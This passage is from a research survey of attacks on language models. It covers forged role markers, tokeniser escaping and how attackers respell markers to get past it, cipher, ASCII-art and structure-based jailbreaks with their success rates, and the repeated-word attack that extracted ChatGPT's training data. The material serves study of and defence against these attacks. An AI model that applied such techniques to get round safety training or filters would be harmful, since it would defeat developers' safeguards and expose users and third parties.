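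They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise which role markers surrounded a piece of neutral text. In a real conversation, the probe rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely, on average, to be reasoning. The average was 83% with the markers removed and 85% when markers labelled the whole conversation as the user's. Sounding like a role therefore had much the same effect inside the model as being labelled with that role.

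Models may never have had a reason to learn the correct rule. In ordinary training conversations, style, layout and special tokens all indicate the same speaker, so a model that relies on any of them performs well. Edelman and colleagues found that a tiny two-layer model identified speakers by their vocabulary after ordinary training. Training against misleading vocabulary made it rely on structure instead, but it still did not distinguish real special tokens from imitations. Larger models showed a similar pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading content, its accuracy rose only slightly on a few kinds of imitation marker and not at all on imitations of Qwen's own. Training against imitation markers did not protect against misleading content.

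### Escaping at the tokeniser

The usual defence against unescaped markers is to turn on an option in Hugging Face's widely used tokeniser software, which then encodes special tokens in a text as ordinary ones. The option covers only the tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most-downloaded chat models and found 67 different tokeniser configurations. In 33 of these, used by 255 of the models, the option missed the markers that enclose tool calls or tool results, where an agent receives text from strangers. Forged turns built only from those markers still gained 9.4 to 19.9 points because the markers were real tokens.

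A more reliable method is to encode the trusted and untrusted parts of the prompt separately, using a copy of the tokeniser that cannot produce special tokens to encode the untrusted parts. If the software joins everything into one string before encoding it, markers in the untrusted text still become special tokens. The defence against non-canonical tokens, which decodes a token sequence and re-encodes it, can cause the same problem when a service applies it to the whole prompt at once.

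Zhan and colleagues then let an attacker adapt to the escaping, first by respelling the markers in six fixed ways and then by searching more than 100 spellings for each model.

| Model | Best attack without escaping | Six respellings | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

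On every model except Qwen, the best spelling used ordinary tokens whose embeddings are close to those of the special tokens. Zhu and colleagues had found the same weakness in filters that delete special tokens from jailbreak prompts. An attacker needs the model's embeddings to find such tokens, so this way around escaping works mainly against open-weight models. Escaping is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and stops attackers who only copy the template.

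### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

*StruQ* (2024) combines escaping with training. It puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data into separate fields, with reserved delimiters between them, and filters those delimiters out of the data. The model learns from examples to follow only the instructions in the trusted field. According to the paper, the trained models resisted a wide range of injections written by people and did better than before against injections found by automated search, with little loss of ability.

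*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the delimiters and the filter but trains with direct preference optimisation, the method that gave poor protection against misspelled requests. It builds its training examples by inserting an unrelated instruction into the data. In one example, the user wants a Python function, and the data contain a description of the function followed by a question about whether dinosaurs exist. Training makes the model more likely to write the function than to answer the question about dinosaurs. This is easier than recognising a misspelled harmful request, because the model only has to learn where an instruction appears, not whether it is dangerous.

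*May I have your Attention?* (2025) notes that both defences brought the success of handwritten attacks close to zero, and that SecAlign did the same for GCG, an automated search. It then presents attacks, designed around the model's architecture, that break defences based on fine-tuning. The near-zero rates therefore apply to the older attacks and do not show that the models had learned a firm boundary between instructions and data. Ye and colleagues suspect that many defended models have only memorised what known attacks look like. They cite tests in which people and adaptive programs almost always broke models that had nearly perfect benchmark scores.

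### Marking every token

A delimiter marks only the edge of a field, so the model has to track which side of it each token is on. *ASIDE* (2025) instead marks each token as instruction or data by rotating the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. For example, a two-number embedding of (3, 1) would become (−1, 3). The same word therefore has a different embedding in each role. An attacker cannot change the rotation by typing text, and a forged marker inside the data is rotated with everything else.

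On Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, this design separated instructions from data better than the standard one and made prompt injections less successful, without safety training. The tests covered only single exchanges, and a long conversation has more than two roles to mark. Edelman and colleagues note that studies of several related designs, including one that adds a role embedding to every token, did not test forged special tokens.

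Edelman and colleagues propose a check that doesn't change the model. The software always has a record of who sent each message, so it can compare the true sender with the one the model appears to identify. Asking the model who wrote a passage worked well until the injected text instructed it to lie. A probe that reads the model's internal activity still caught those attacks, and it separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly. The probe worked best when the researchers trained it on conversations made of random tokens, which contained no attacks. It cannot detect an injection that persuades the model without imitating anyone.

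### Is this just a software injection flaw?

Edelman and colleagues and *Separator Injection Attack* both compare forged markers to SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and special characters in the text change what the command does. Programmers fix this by escaping those characters or by sending the command and the text separately, and nobody blames the database's design. On this view, forged markers exploit a mistake in the surrounding software rather than a weakness in the model.

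The comparison with database injection fits unescaped markers well, because the software decides which tokens the model receives and the developer can correct its mistake without retraining the model. But a database follows a fixed grammar, so correctly escaped text can never become a command. Escaping gives no such guarantee with a language model, which relies only on learned tendencies. Zhan and colleagues recovered most of the attack's success after escaping by using ordinary tokens with embeddings similar to those of the markers.

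Imitation markers do not fit the comparison. The software has correctly marked who is speaking with special tokens, but the model relies on other cues. This is therefore a weakness of the model, though software that monitors it can help.

A missing template can begin as a software error, which a hosted service can prevent by always applying the template itself. The resulting loss of refusals comes from the model's training. Someone who runs an open-weight model without the template isn't injecting anything, because they already control the software, so escaping cannot help.

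## Ciphers, pictures made of characters, and unusual layouts

Forged markers cause a model to misidentify who is speaking. A prompt can also be unusual only in how it presents its content, such as the punctuation between its parts, a cipher, or a table instead of a sentence. Anyone who can send text can write such a prompt. The mildest forms occur all the time, because every prompt writer has to choose a layout.

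### How layout changes accuracy

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested choices that should not affect a prompt's meaning. They wrote a grammar that turns one format into equivalent ones. If a prompt labels its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", for example, the grammar can put the labels in capitals, replace the colons or add a line break between the parts. For each of 53 classification tasks, they drew ten formats at random and computed

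spread = highest accuracy in any format − lowest accuracy in any format.

The median spread was 7.5 points across several Llama 2 and Falcon models. The largest was 76 points, between two formats given to the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, instruction tuning and extra worked examples in the prompt did not remove the effect. Testing more formats cannot narrow a spread, so the spreads measured with ten formats are lower bounds.

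No format was best for every model, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. In a comparison of the Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, when one model led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time.

Many prompts show the model a few solved examples before the real question. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 alternatives for the character that separates these examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. Using a larger model did not reduce the variation, which on a test of common sense was 40 points for Llama's 70-billion-parameter version and 29.1 for the 8-billion one. Telling the model which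 separator the prompt used raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

GPT-4o's scores on MMLU averaged 69.3% across the 30 separator characters, but ranged from 33.0% to 78.6%. The question mark produced the lowest score and alone accounts for more than half of the variance. GPT-4o therefore performed adequately with most separators and very poorly with one. The question mark is also not really a neutral separator, since it has a meaning of its own.

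Token boundaries probably explain some layout effects. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) appended neutral endings, such as a blank line, to programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary tokeniser solved between 0% and 34% of the problems, depending on the ending. In normal code, a tokeniser often merges a line break and the spaces after it into one token. A prompt that stops at the line break contains only part of that token, so the model has to continue from a sequence that was rare in its training data.

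### The model or the scoring?

Part of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions in 12 templates and compared two scoring methods. The usual method for multiple-choice questions uses only the probability the model gives to each option. A model that would write "The correct answer is B" may give the bare letter a low probability, so this method can mark a right answer wrong.

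On a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points under the probability method, but half a point when another model judged the written answers. The ranking of four open-weight models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. This objection applies directly to Sclar and colleagues, whose main results use the probability method.

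*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports it with 140,000 answers from four models. The prompts asked for answers in different output formats, and accuracy depended strongly on whether the scoring program could extract an answer. Outside a benchmark, an answer that can't be extracted is still a failure if another program has to read it.

Some sensitivity remains even with better scoring, though. Human annotators checked some of the answers that Hua and colleagues had collected, and for 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. The average score can still stay the same, because answers that change from right to wrong can offset those that change from wrong to right.

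Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure these changes directly. Let *Y* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let a model answer every question in several versions. The variance of *Y* splits into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = variance between the questions' average scores + average variance within a question.

The model's brittleness is the second part divided by the total. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four versions and another in two of four. The average scores are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The brittleness is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds. Brittleness reached about a half in their tests. Each model answered each version only once, so this figure also includes ordinary random variation.

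They also measured how far accuracy fell under the worst change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Characters added around the prompt | Context added | Paraphrase | Changes within words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 7.5 |
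| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 9.4 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial frontier models are about as sensitive as open-weight ones. Their results support this for typos and other damage to words. But stray spaces, quotation marks and line breaks around the prompt hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, while they lowered the smallest Llama's score by over 20 points. GPT-5 might also have done better with its normal amount of reasoning.

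Format effects can return when inputs are long. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same invented facts as Markdown, plain text, prose and tables. Recall was nearly perfect in every format up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between formats, and the gaps grew as the text approached each model's maximum length. Some formats needed 22% to 37% more tokens than plain text, which brought models closer to that maximum. The extra tokens cannot fully explain the gaps, because the best format for one model was sometimes the worst for another.

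### Training a model to ignore layout

The obvious remedy is to train a model on many layouts of the same task. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) did this in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, training four base models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 others with different kinds of task. Training on varied templates generally helped. The smallest Llama's score on its worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale where 1 means the answer matches the expected wording exactly. Even so, the gap between the best and worst templates remained 40% to 57% of performance. This scoring penalises correct answers that are worded differently, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies here too.

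Using a single template in each training batch was the most dependable method for small models, and one of the simplest. When a batch contained every template of the same example, the templates pulled 57% to 64% of the model's weights in conflicting directions, and the changes partly cancelled out. Two other methods, both more elaborate, penalised the model for treating equivalent prompts differently. Both reduced this difference during training, but the benefit mostly disappeared on new tasks.

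### Requests in cipher

All these studies measure accuracy on harmless tasks. A cipher could affect refusals more than accuracy, through mismatched generalisation, if a model learned to read it in pre-training but refusal training rarely included it.

Yuan and colleagues presented an early test, CipherChat, in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (2023). They explained a cipher to the model, showed it sample exchanges and then held the whole conversation in that cipher. GPT-4 gave harmful answers more readily than the weaker ChatGPT, which was worse at using the ciphers. The title refers to the fact that a disguised request can only do harm if the model is capable enough to understand it.

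One of their variants kept the role play and the harmful sample exchanges but used ordinary language instead of a cipher. In most cases it worked better than the real ciphers, so the role play and examples must account for much of the success. Wei and colleagues similarly found that encoding alone had much less effect on GPT-4 than encoding combined with other tricks.

### Pictures made of characters

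ArtPrompt (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the most revealing word of a harmful request with a picture of that word made from ordinary characters. A person sees large letters, but the model receives the picture row by row, as one long sequence of tokens.

The shape of a picture made of characters is hard for a language model to recover. In a picture 30 characters wide, a character and the one directly below it are 31 positions apart in the text, counting the line break. The tokeniser also merges runs of spaces or repeated symbols, and a token's embedding may contain little information about how many characters the token covers. To line up the columns, the model has to work out these lengths and keep count across every row.

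Jiang and colleagues tested this ability separately by asking five leading models of the time to name letters and digits drawn in this way. All five did poorly, yet the attack often worked on them. It could still work because it hid only part of the request, and the rest of the sentence narrowed down what the missing word could be. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model deciphering the picture may also fail to check whether it should answer.

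A reading test like this is useful because it measures comprehension without harmful content. When a model that cannot read the pictures gives no harmful answers, its safety training may have played no part.

### Trees, tables and program code

In *StructuralSleight*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2024) studied what they call uncommon text-organisation structures. They put the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench into 12 structures, including trees, flow charts, tables and program code, and left blanks for the model to fill in. They then hid the request inside the structure, either by encoding it or by placing it among harmless tasks, and also tested all three methods together. The table gives the attack success rates, as judged by GPT-4o.

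| Model | Average of 12 structures | Best structure | Best structure with one disguise | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 90.4% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 3.7% | 28.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.5% | 37.7% | 94.6% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 7.4% | 17.5% | 95.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.4% | 1.7% | 82.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.8% | 29.4% | 92.3% | 46.0% |

These models are now several generations old, so the rates are of historical interest. Structure alone had little effect on any model except GPT-3.5 and, to some extent, GPT-4o. Reaching the high rates also required a disguise, and each of those rates comes from the best of 24 combinations of structure and disguise. Averaged over all 24, the rate was about 32% for Claude 2.0 and about 61% for GPT-4o.

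On a smaller set of requests, Li and colleagues compared their method with PAIR and TAP, two attacks in which a second model keeps rewording the request. TAP succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude 3 Opus, while the most successful disguised structures reached 98% and 82%. But Li and colleagues copied the PAIR and TAP rates from the original papers, where the judges and model versions may have differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

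Li and colleagues attribute the results partly to the rarity of the structures, but did not measure how rare each one is. Their list includes JSON, HTML tables and Python code, which are all common on the web. A Python class was the most successful structure on four of the six models, the opposite of what we would expect if rarer structures worked better.

The structures also changed the task from answering a direct question to completing a form in rich detail. A model may comply because it has learned to finish what it is given, even if the layout is familiar. Testing a plain numbered list with the same blanks would have separated this effect from that of the unusual layout, but the study had no such control. Li and colleagues name competing objectives as a second cause.

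They tested the parts of the attack separately on GPT-4o. A graph structure alone succeeded on 37.7% of requests and a character code alone on 7.5%, while the best combination reached 94.6%, far more than the sum of the two. The structure therefore contributed something, though this may have been due to the form-filling rather than the layout.

Combining all three methods worked less well than combining structure with one disguise. Li and colleagues suspect that the combined prompts were too complicated for the models. A simpler explanation for the two Claude models is that they already refused nearly all requests hidden among harmless tasks, so adding those tasks to a successful attack made them more likely to refuse.

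Complicated answers are also harder to judge. The automated judge agreed with human labels on 87.5% of 520 GPT-4 answers to the most complex prompts, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

### Obscure wording

A request can have unusual vocabulary but normal characters and layout. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite harmful requests in obscure, ornate English. It compared the results with PAIR and with DeepInception, which wraps a request in nested fictional scenes. "Out-of-distribution" means unlike the data a model was trained on.

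| Model | Obscure wording | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 93.7% | 77.9% | 96.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.6% | 8.2% | 30.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.8% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.1% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 25.5% | 14.7% | 1.3% |
| ChatGPT | 89.3% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4 | 27.0% | 25.3% | 23.2% |

Every prompt combined the obscure wording with familiar jailbreak instructions, such as an order not to apologise, and Huang and colleagues do not report how well those instructions worked in plain English. An attack counted as a success if any of its five versions got an answer without a typical refusal phrase. The success rate rose with the number of versions, so some of the advantage comes from repeated attempts. People agreed with the refusal-phrase test on about 96% of 496 answers, so it was more reliable than its simplicity suggests.

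Their analysis of Llama 2 suggests that obscure wording alone is a weak attack. They plotted the model's internal representations of different prompts in two dimensions. Harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups, and harmful requests in obscure English mostly stayed with the harmful group. Adding the jailbreak instructions moved them away from that group, and combining the instructions with obscure wording moved them further. This is consistent with the instructions producing much of the attack's effect and the wording adding to it, although the plot doesn't show what causes a refusal.

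There is also evidence for the opposite view, from a defence in which ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts before they reached Llama 2 70B. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 24%, which Huang and colleagues attribute mainly to the clearer wording. But ChatGPT paraphrased the whole prompt, so it could also have weakened the jailbreak instructions. The same defence made no difference for GPT-4.

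### Why a stronger model can be more or less vulnerable

Two abilities pull in opposite directions when a request is encoded. Let *d* be the probability that a model works out what the request means, and let *r* be the probability that it refuses a harmful request once it has done so. A useful harmful answer then has the probability

*s* = *d* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose a weak model has *d* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1, a stronger one has *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.2, and the strongest has *d* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.95. The attack succeeds about 5% of the time on the weakest model, 64% on the middle one and 5% on the strongest. It usually fails on the weakest model because that model doesn't understand the request, and on the strongest because that model refuses it.

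The rising part of this curve has good support. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than ChatGPT in CipherChat, and Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand the encoded text. The falling part is harder to establish. Li and colleagues used the same kinds of disguise on five models, so their results allow a rough check. This table averages their success rates over the four structures they chose for each model.

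| Disguise | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 2.0 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 22% | 11% | 1% | 10% |
| Standard character encoding | 25% | 87% | 88% | 1% | 81% |
| Number code | 43% | 68% | 8% | 63% | 0% |
| Reversed text | 51% | 75% | 1% | 17% | 41% |
| Shuffled letters | 11% | 43% | 79% | 48% | 2% |
| Substituted symbols | 9% | 5% | 15% | 63% | 2% |
| Harmless tasks around the request | 26% | 88% | 3% | 3% | 31% |

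Each model is more vulnerable to some codes than to others, so general capability alone doesn't explain vulnerability. From Claude 2.0 to Claude 3 Opus, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 1% with the standard encoding but rose from 8% to 63% with the number code. The newer model may have learned to refuse requests in the first code while gaining the ability to read the second. This is only a guess without a separate reading test, because Claude 3 Opus may instead have failed to decode the standard encoding. Llama 3's near-zero rates on the number code could likewise reflect either refusal or a failure to decode.

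Obscure English removes most of this doubt, because a large model can usually read it. In both Llama families, attacks succeeded less often against the larger model, with the success rate falling from 67% to 51% in Llama 2 and from 31% to 26% in Llama 3. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but its heading and figures support this result. Two pairs of models are weak evidence, and post-training may have differed between sizes.

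Work from 2026 suggests that the balance may have shifted since then. Newer models often reason before they answer, which helped Qwen-3-4B refuse misspelled requests. Reasoning could also help models refuse requests written in cipher, because a model that writes out the decoded request as it reasons can then read it in plain wording, the form that refusal training covers best. This raises *r* in the formula.

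Tools for running code raise *d*, as Graves found using invisible but harmless instructions. A model with such a tool doesn't need to have learned an encoding well in pre-training to decode it, so a model's inability to read an encoding unaided offers less protection than it did in 2023.

A low success rate for encoded attacks in a developer's safety report is informative only if the report also shows that the model can read the same encoding when the content is harmless. Otherwise, the attacks may have failed only because the model couldn't read the encoding, and the next version could become less safe just by learning to read it.

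### Catching disguised requests

A developer can decode text in common encodings before passing it to a guard classifier that cannot read them, but an attacker can invent a new code and explain it in the prompt. Checking the model's answer as well helps if the answer is in plain language, but fails if it is in the same code as the prompt, as in CipherChat, unless the guard can read that code.

Another approach is to flag text that looks improbable. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If a text has *n* tokens and the model gives each one the probability *p*ᵢ, given the tokens before it, then

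perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*ᵢ).

Perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a text, and is 50 if every token has a probability of 1/50. Huang and colleagues measured it with GPT-2 and found that obscure harmful requests had a higher average perplexity than plain ones. But the perplexities of the complete attack prompts overlapped with those of harmless requests, so a threshold low enough to stop the attacks would also have blocked some ordinary users. The jailbreak instructions were in normal English, which probably lowered the attack prompts' perplexity.

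A filter could avoid this dilution by measuring short passages separately, but it would then flag more of the tables, code and encoded data that people paste into prompts for legitimate reasons. Li and colleagues foresee the same problem for structured input and suggest combining perplexity with analysing what the structure contains. They also propose training models on harmful requests in unusual structures, but they tested neither idea. Sadrieh and Štefánik had limited success with harmless templates, which suggests that such training might not carry over well to structures it leaves out.

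## One token repeated many times

A perplexity filter, which flags text that is hard to predict, would miss a prompt that repeats one common word many times, because each repeat is easy to predict. The prompt's tokens and their boundaries are ordinary, but natural text almost never contains the same token hundreds of times in a row. Many language models cannot keep repeating the word and drift into unrelated text. Under-trained tokens also make models fail at repetition, but this failure occurs with a well-trained token. In 2023, researchers found that some of the unrelated text ChatGPT produced in this way was copied from its training data.

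### What ChatGPT wrote

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a ChatGPT model, to repeat a single word forever. The model wrote the word several hundred times and then switched to other text, a change they call divergence. Most of the new text was nonsense, but a small part matched web pages word for word. The matching text included poems, code, research paper abstracts and people's contact details.

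*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' own account for general readers, says that Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour by chance on 11 July 2023 while working on a different attack. The team did not recognise the copied text until 31 July. Several other people came across the same behaviour in early August but did not realise that the model was reproducing training data.

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers merged four public collections of training text into a nine-terabyte dataset and searched it for the model's output. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. They chose that length by comparing the collections with news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, the longest overlap was 25 tokens, which they doubled to be safe.

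A match does not prove that OpenAI used that copy of the text, but 50 identical tokens are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The method is more likely to miss memorised text than to identify it wrongly, because the nine terabytes cover only part of the web. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the model's outputs and found 150 online, while the dataset contained only 70.

The researchers recovered over 10,000 different memorised passages for $200 in fees. The peer-reviewed version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171. The longest passage, from a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long. Of 15,000 outputs checked for personal information, 16.9% contained details that also appeared in the dataset.

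### What post-training had hidden

Before this, GPT-3.5 Turbo had seemed to reveal unusually little of its training data. When Nasr and colleagues prompted it with short fragments of text, 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to memorised passages. The figure was 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat a word raised its rate about 150-fold, to roughly 3%.

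The researchers then took the 1,000 longest recovered passages and gave both models each passage without its last 50 tokens. The chat model completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, and the Instruct model completed 75%. The chat model had produced all of these passages itself, so it still had them in memory. Post-training had made it much less likely to write them, and a test that used only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem.

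### Only single tokens work

The attack worked only with single-token words. With words of more than one token, the model either kept repeating the word or declined the task. Nasr and colleagues measured the difference on the Instruct model, whose token probabilities are available. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the probability of another repeat fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. The task looks the same to a user in both cases, but the model's ability to do it depends on how the tokeniser splits the word.

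Repeating the most effective single-token words produced over 100 times as much memorised text as repeating the least effective ones, partly because the model diverged more often and partly because more of the text it produced after diverging was memorised.

### OpenAI's response

The researchers informed OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix. ChatGPT then began to flag requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its terms of service and content policy, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why* dates the restriction to a few days after the paper. The article's reasons for the restriction, such as that endless repetition is not useful, come from the chatbot rather than OpenAI.

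*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* argues that blocking the request does not fix the underlying weaknesses, which are that the model can diverge and that it has memorised training text. The 2025 paper supports the point about memorisation. Its researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat behaviour, and up to 24% of the model's answers then contained memorised text. Fine-tuning also drew memorised text from GPT-4, in up to 20% of answers, although asking GPT-4 to repeat a word had not.

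### Attention sinks

The most detailed explanation of divergence comes from Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. It concerns attention, the part of a language model that lets each token take in information from itself and the tokens before it. In each layer, every token *j* offers a list of numbers *v*ⱼ, called its value, and token *i* receives a weighted average:

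*z*ᵢ = the sum of αᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ over all tokens *j* up to *i*.

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. A layer contains many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights.

Because the weights must add up to 1, a head must still give weight to some token even when no earlier token is relevant. Most of the weight usually goes to the first token, whose value adds little to the average. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. Sinks seem to help models write fluently.

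The model must start by identifying the first token. In Llama 2, Yona and colleagues found that heads in the first layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never brings it information from another token. Its state after the first layer is therefore recognisably different from that of later tokens. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to this difference by making the token's internal state extremely large, and this large state attracts attention in later layers.

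### Why a long run looks like many first tokens

Suppose that *k* other tokens come before a run of *n* identical ones. All the tokens in the run have the same value *v* in the first layer. If the last of them gives a total weight of β to the *k* earlier tokens, it receives

*z* = (1 − β)*v* + the sum of αⱼ*v*ⱼ over the *k* earlier tokens.

A token on its own would receive exactly *v*. The two differ by at most 2*r*β, where *r* is the length of the longest value. As the run grows, β shrinks towards zero. For example, with ten earlier tokens and equal weights, β is 20% (10/50) for a run of 40 tokens and 1% (10/1,000) for a run of 990. The last token in a long run therefore ends in almost the same state as a token with nothing before it.

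Information about position does not prevent this. The models in the study encode position by rotating the numbers that determine the weights, but an average of identical values is the same whatever the weights are. Yona and colleagues proved that the result holds through any number of layers as the run becomes infinitely long. They also measured the difference in the first layer of Llama 2, where it became small within 500 repeats.

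The same reasoning may explain why only single-token words worked on ChatGPT. Repeating a two-token word produces a run of alternating tokens, and the average of their two different values doesn't match the state of either token alone.

Two later studies support the idea that identical tokens become hard to tell apart. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) compared ordinary text with repeated tokens in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM, an older model. With repeated tokens, the size and spread of the internal states became nearly the same at every position, so every token resembled a sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) measured how strongly the first token acted as a sink in five models. The score was 0.000 in all five when every token was the same. Adding one different token raised it to 0.68–0.80 in Llama 2 and 0.42–0.55 in Qwen2, but it stayed near zero in the small model Pythia 1B.

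### Switching off the neurons

Yona and colleagues tested whether the neurons they had identified cause the large states by setting the neurons' output to zero in two versions of Llama, Llama 3 and Mistral. The states shrank for both the real first token and the repeated ones. This is good evidence that the same few neurons are responsible in both cases.

Creating the false sinks took 450 repeats in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some words never created them in Llama 2, so the effect also depends on which word is repeated.

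The proposed patch leaves the neuron's activation unchanged on the first token. On every later token, it sets the activation to its value on the second token, where the neuron is normally inactive. In the examples given, patched models kept repeating the word, but the paper does not report how often the patch fails. Across three models, scores on five standard benchmarks changed by −1.8 to +1.0 points. Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible, although Mistral's scores fell slightly on all five.

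A filter that blocks long repetitions would be simpler, but the researchers also produced false sinks with sequences of different tokens that affect the same attention head. The filter would miss these sequences, while the patch should stop them because it acts on the neurons and not on the text. Nobody has measured whether these sequences make a model reveal training data.

### From divergence to training data

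The experiments on neurons explain how a model loses track of where its input begins, but Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear why the model would then write memorised text. They studied only open-weight models, while the large-scale extraction was from ChatGPT. The same mechanism may be at work there, but outsiders cannot check because ChatGPT's weights are secret.

In pre-training, developers join many documents into one sequence and put a special token between them, so a model learns to ignore everything before that token and start afresh. Before the neurons were known, Nasr and colleagues suggested that a long run of one word may have the same effect. In Llama 7B, the internal state of the repeated tokens did approach that of the special token that opens a text. A chat model that starts afresh in this way might ignore the conversation and write text that could open a web page, including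 text from pages it has memorised.

But starting afresh cannot be enough by itself to make a model produce memorised text, because open models often diverge and rarely produce such text. The 2025 paper found divergence in all 12 open models it tested. Llama 65B reproduced training text in less than 0.14% of cases, and two Pythia models did so in less than 0.05%. Yona and colleagues give an example from a larger Pythia model, but the output only paraphrases a web page about 3D printing and would not pass the 50-token test.

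Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, repeated the attack on six open-weight models with 500 prompts each. For comparison, they prompted the models with five-token fragments of Wikipedia. The table shows the share of answers that contained at least 50 tokens of training text, excluding highly repetitive matches.

| Model | Type | Repeated word | Wikipedia fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
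| Llama 1 65B | Base | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.2% | 8.6% |
| OLMo 7B | Base | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Post-trained | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | Post-trained | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | Post-trained | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two larger base models had clearly memorised a lot of text, but repeating a token was a poor way to extract it. Llama 2 70B diverged on 78% of the prompts, but almost never into memorised text. ChatGPT was an exception, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times, which is known to increase memorisation.

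Ko and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the model's uncertainty about its next token. They measured this by the entropy

*H* = −(the sum of *p* log *p* over all tokens in the vocabulary),

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In Llama 2 70B, entropy rose sharply and stayed high just before memorised text appeared. They argue that this state is necessary for such text but does not guarantee it. However, a rate of 0.2% amounts to one answer in 500, so repetition can have supplied very few cases for comparison.

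### Newer models

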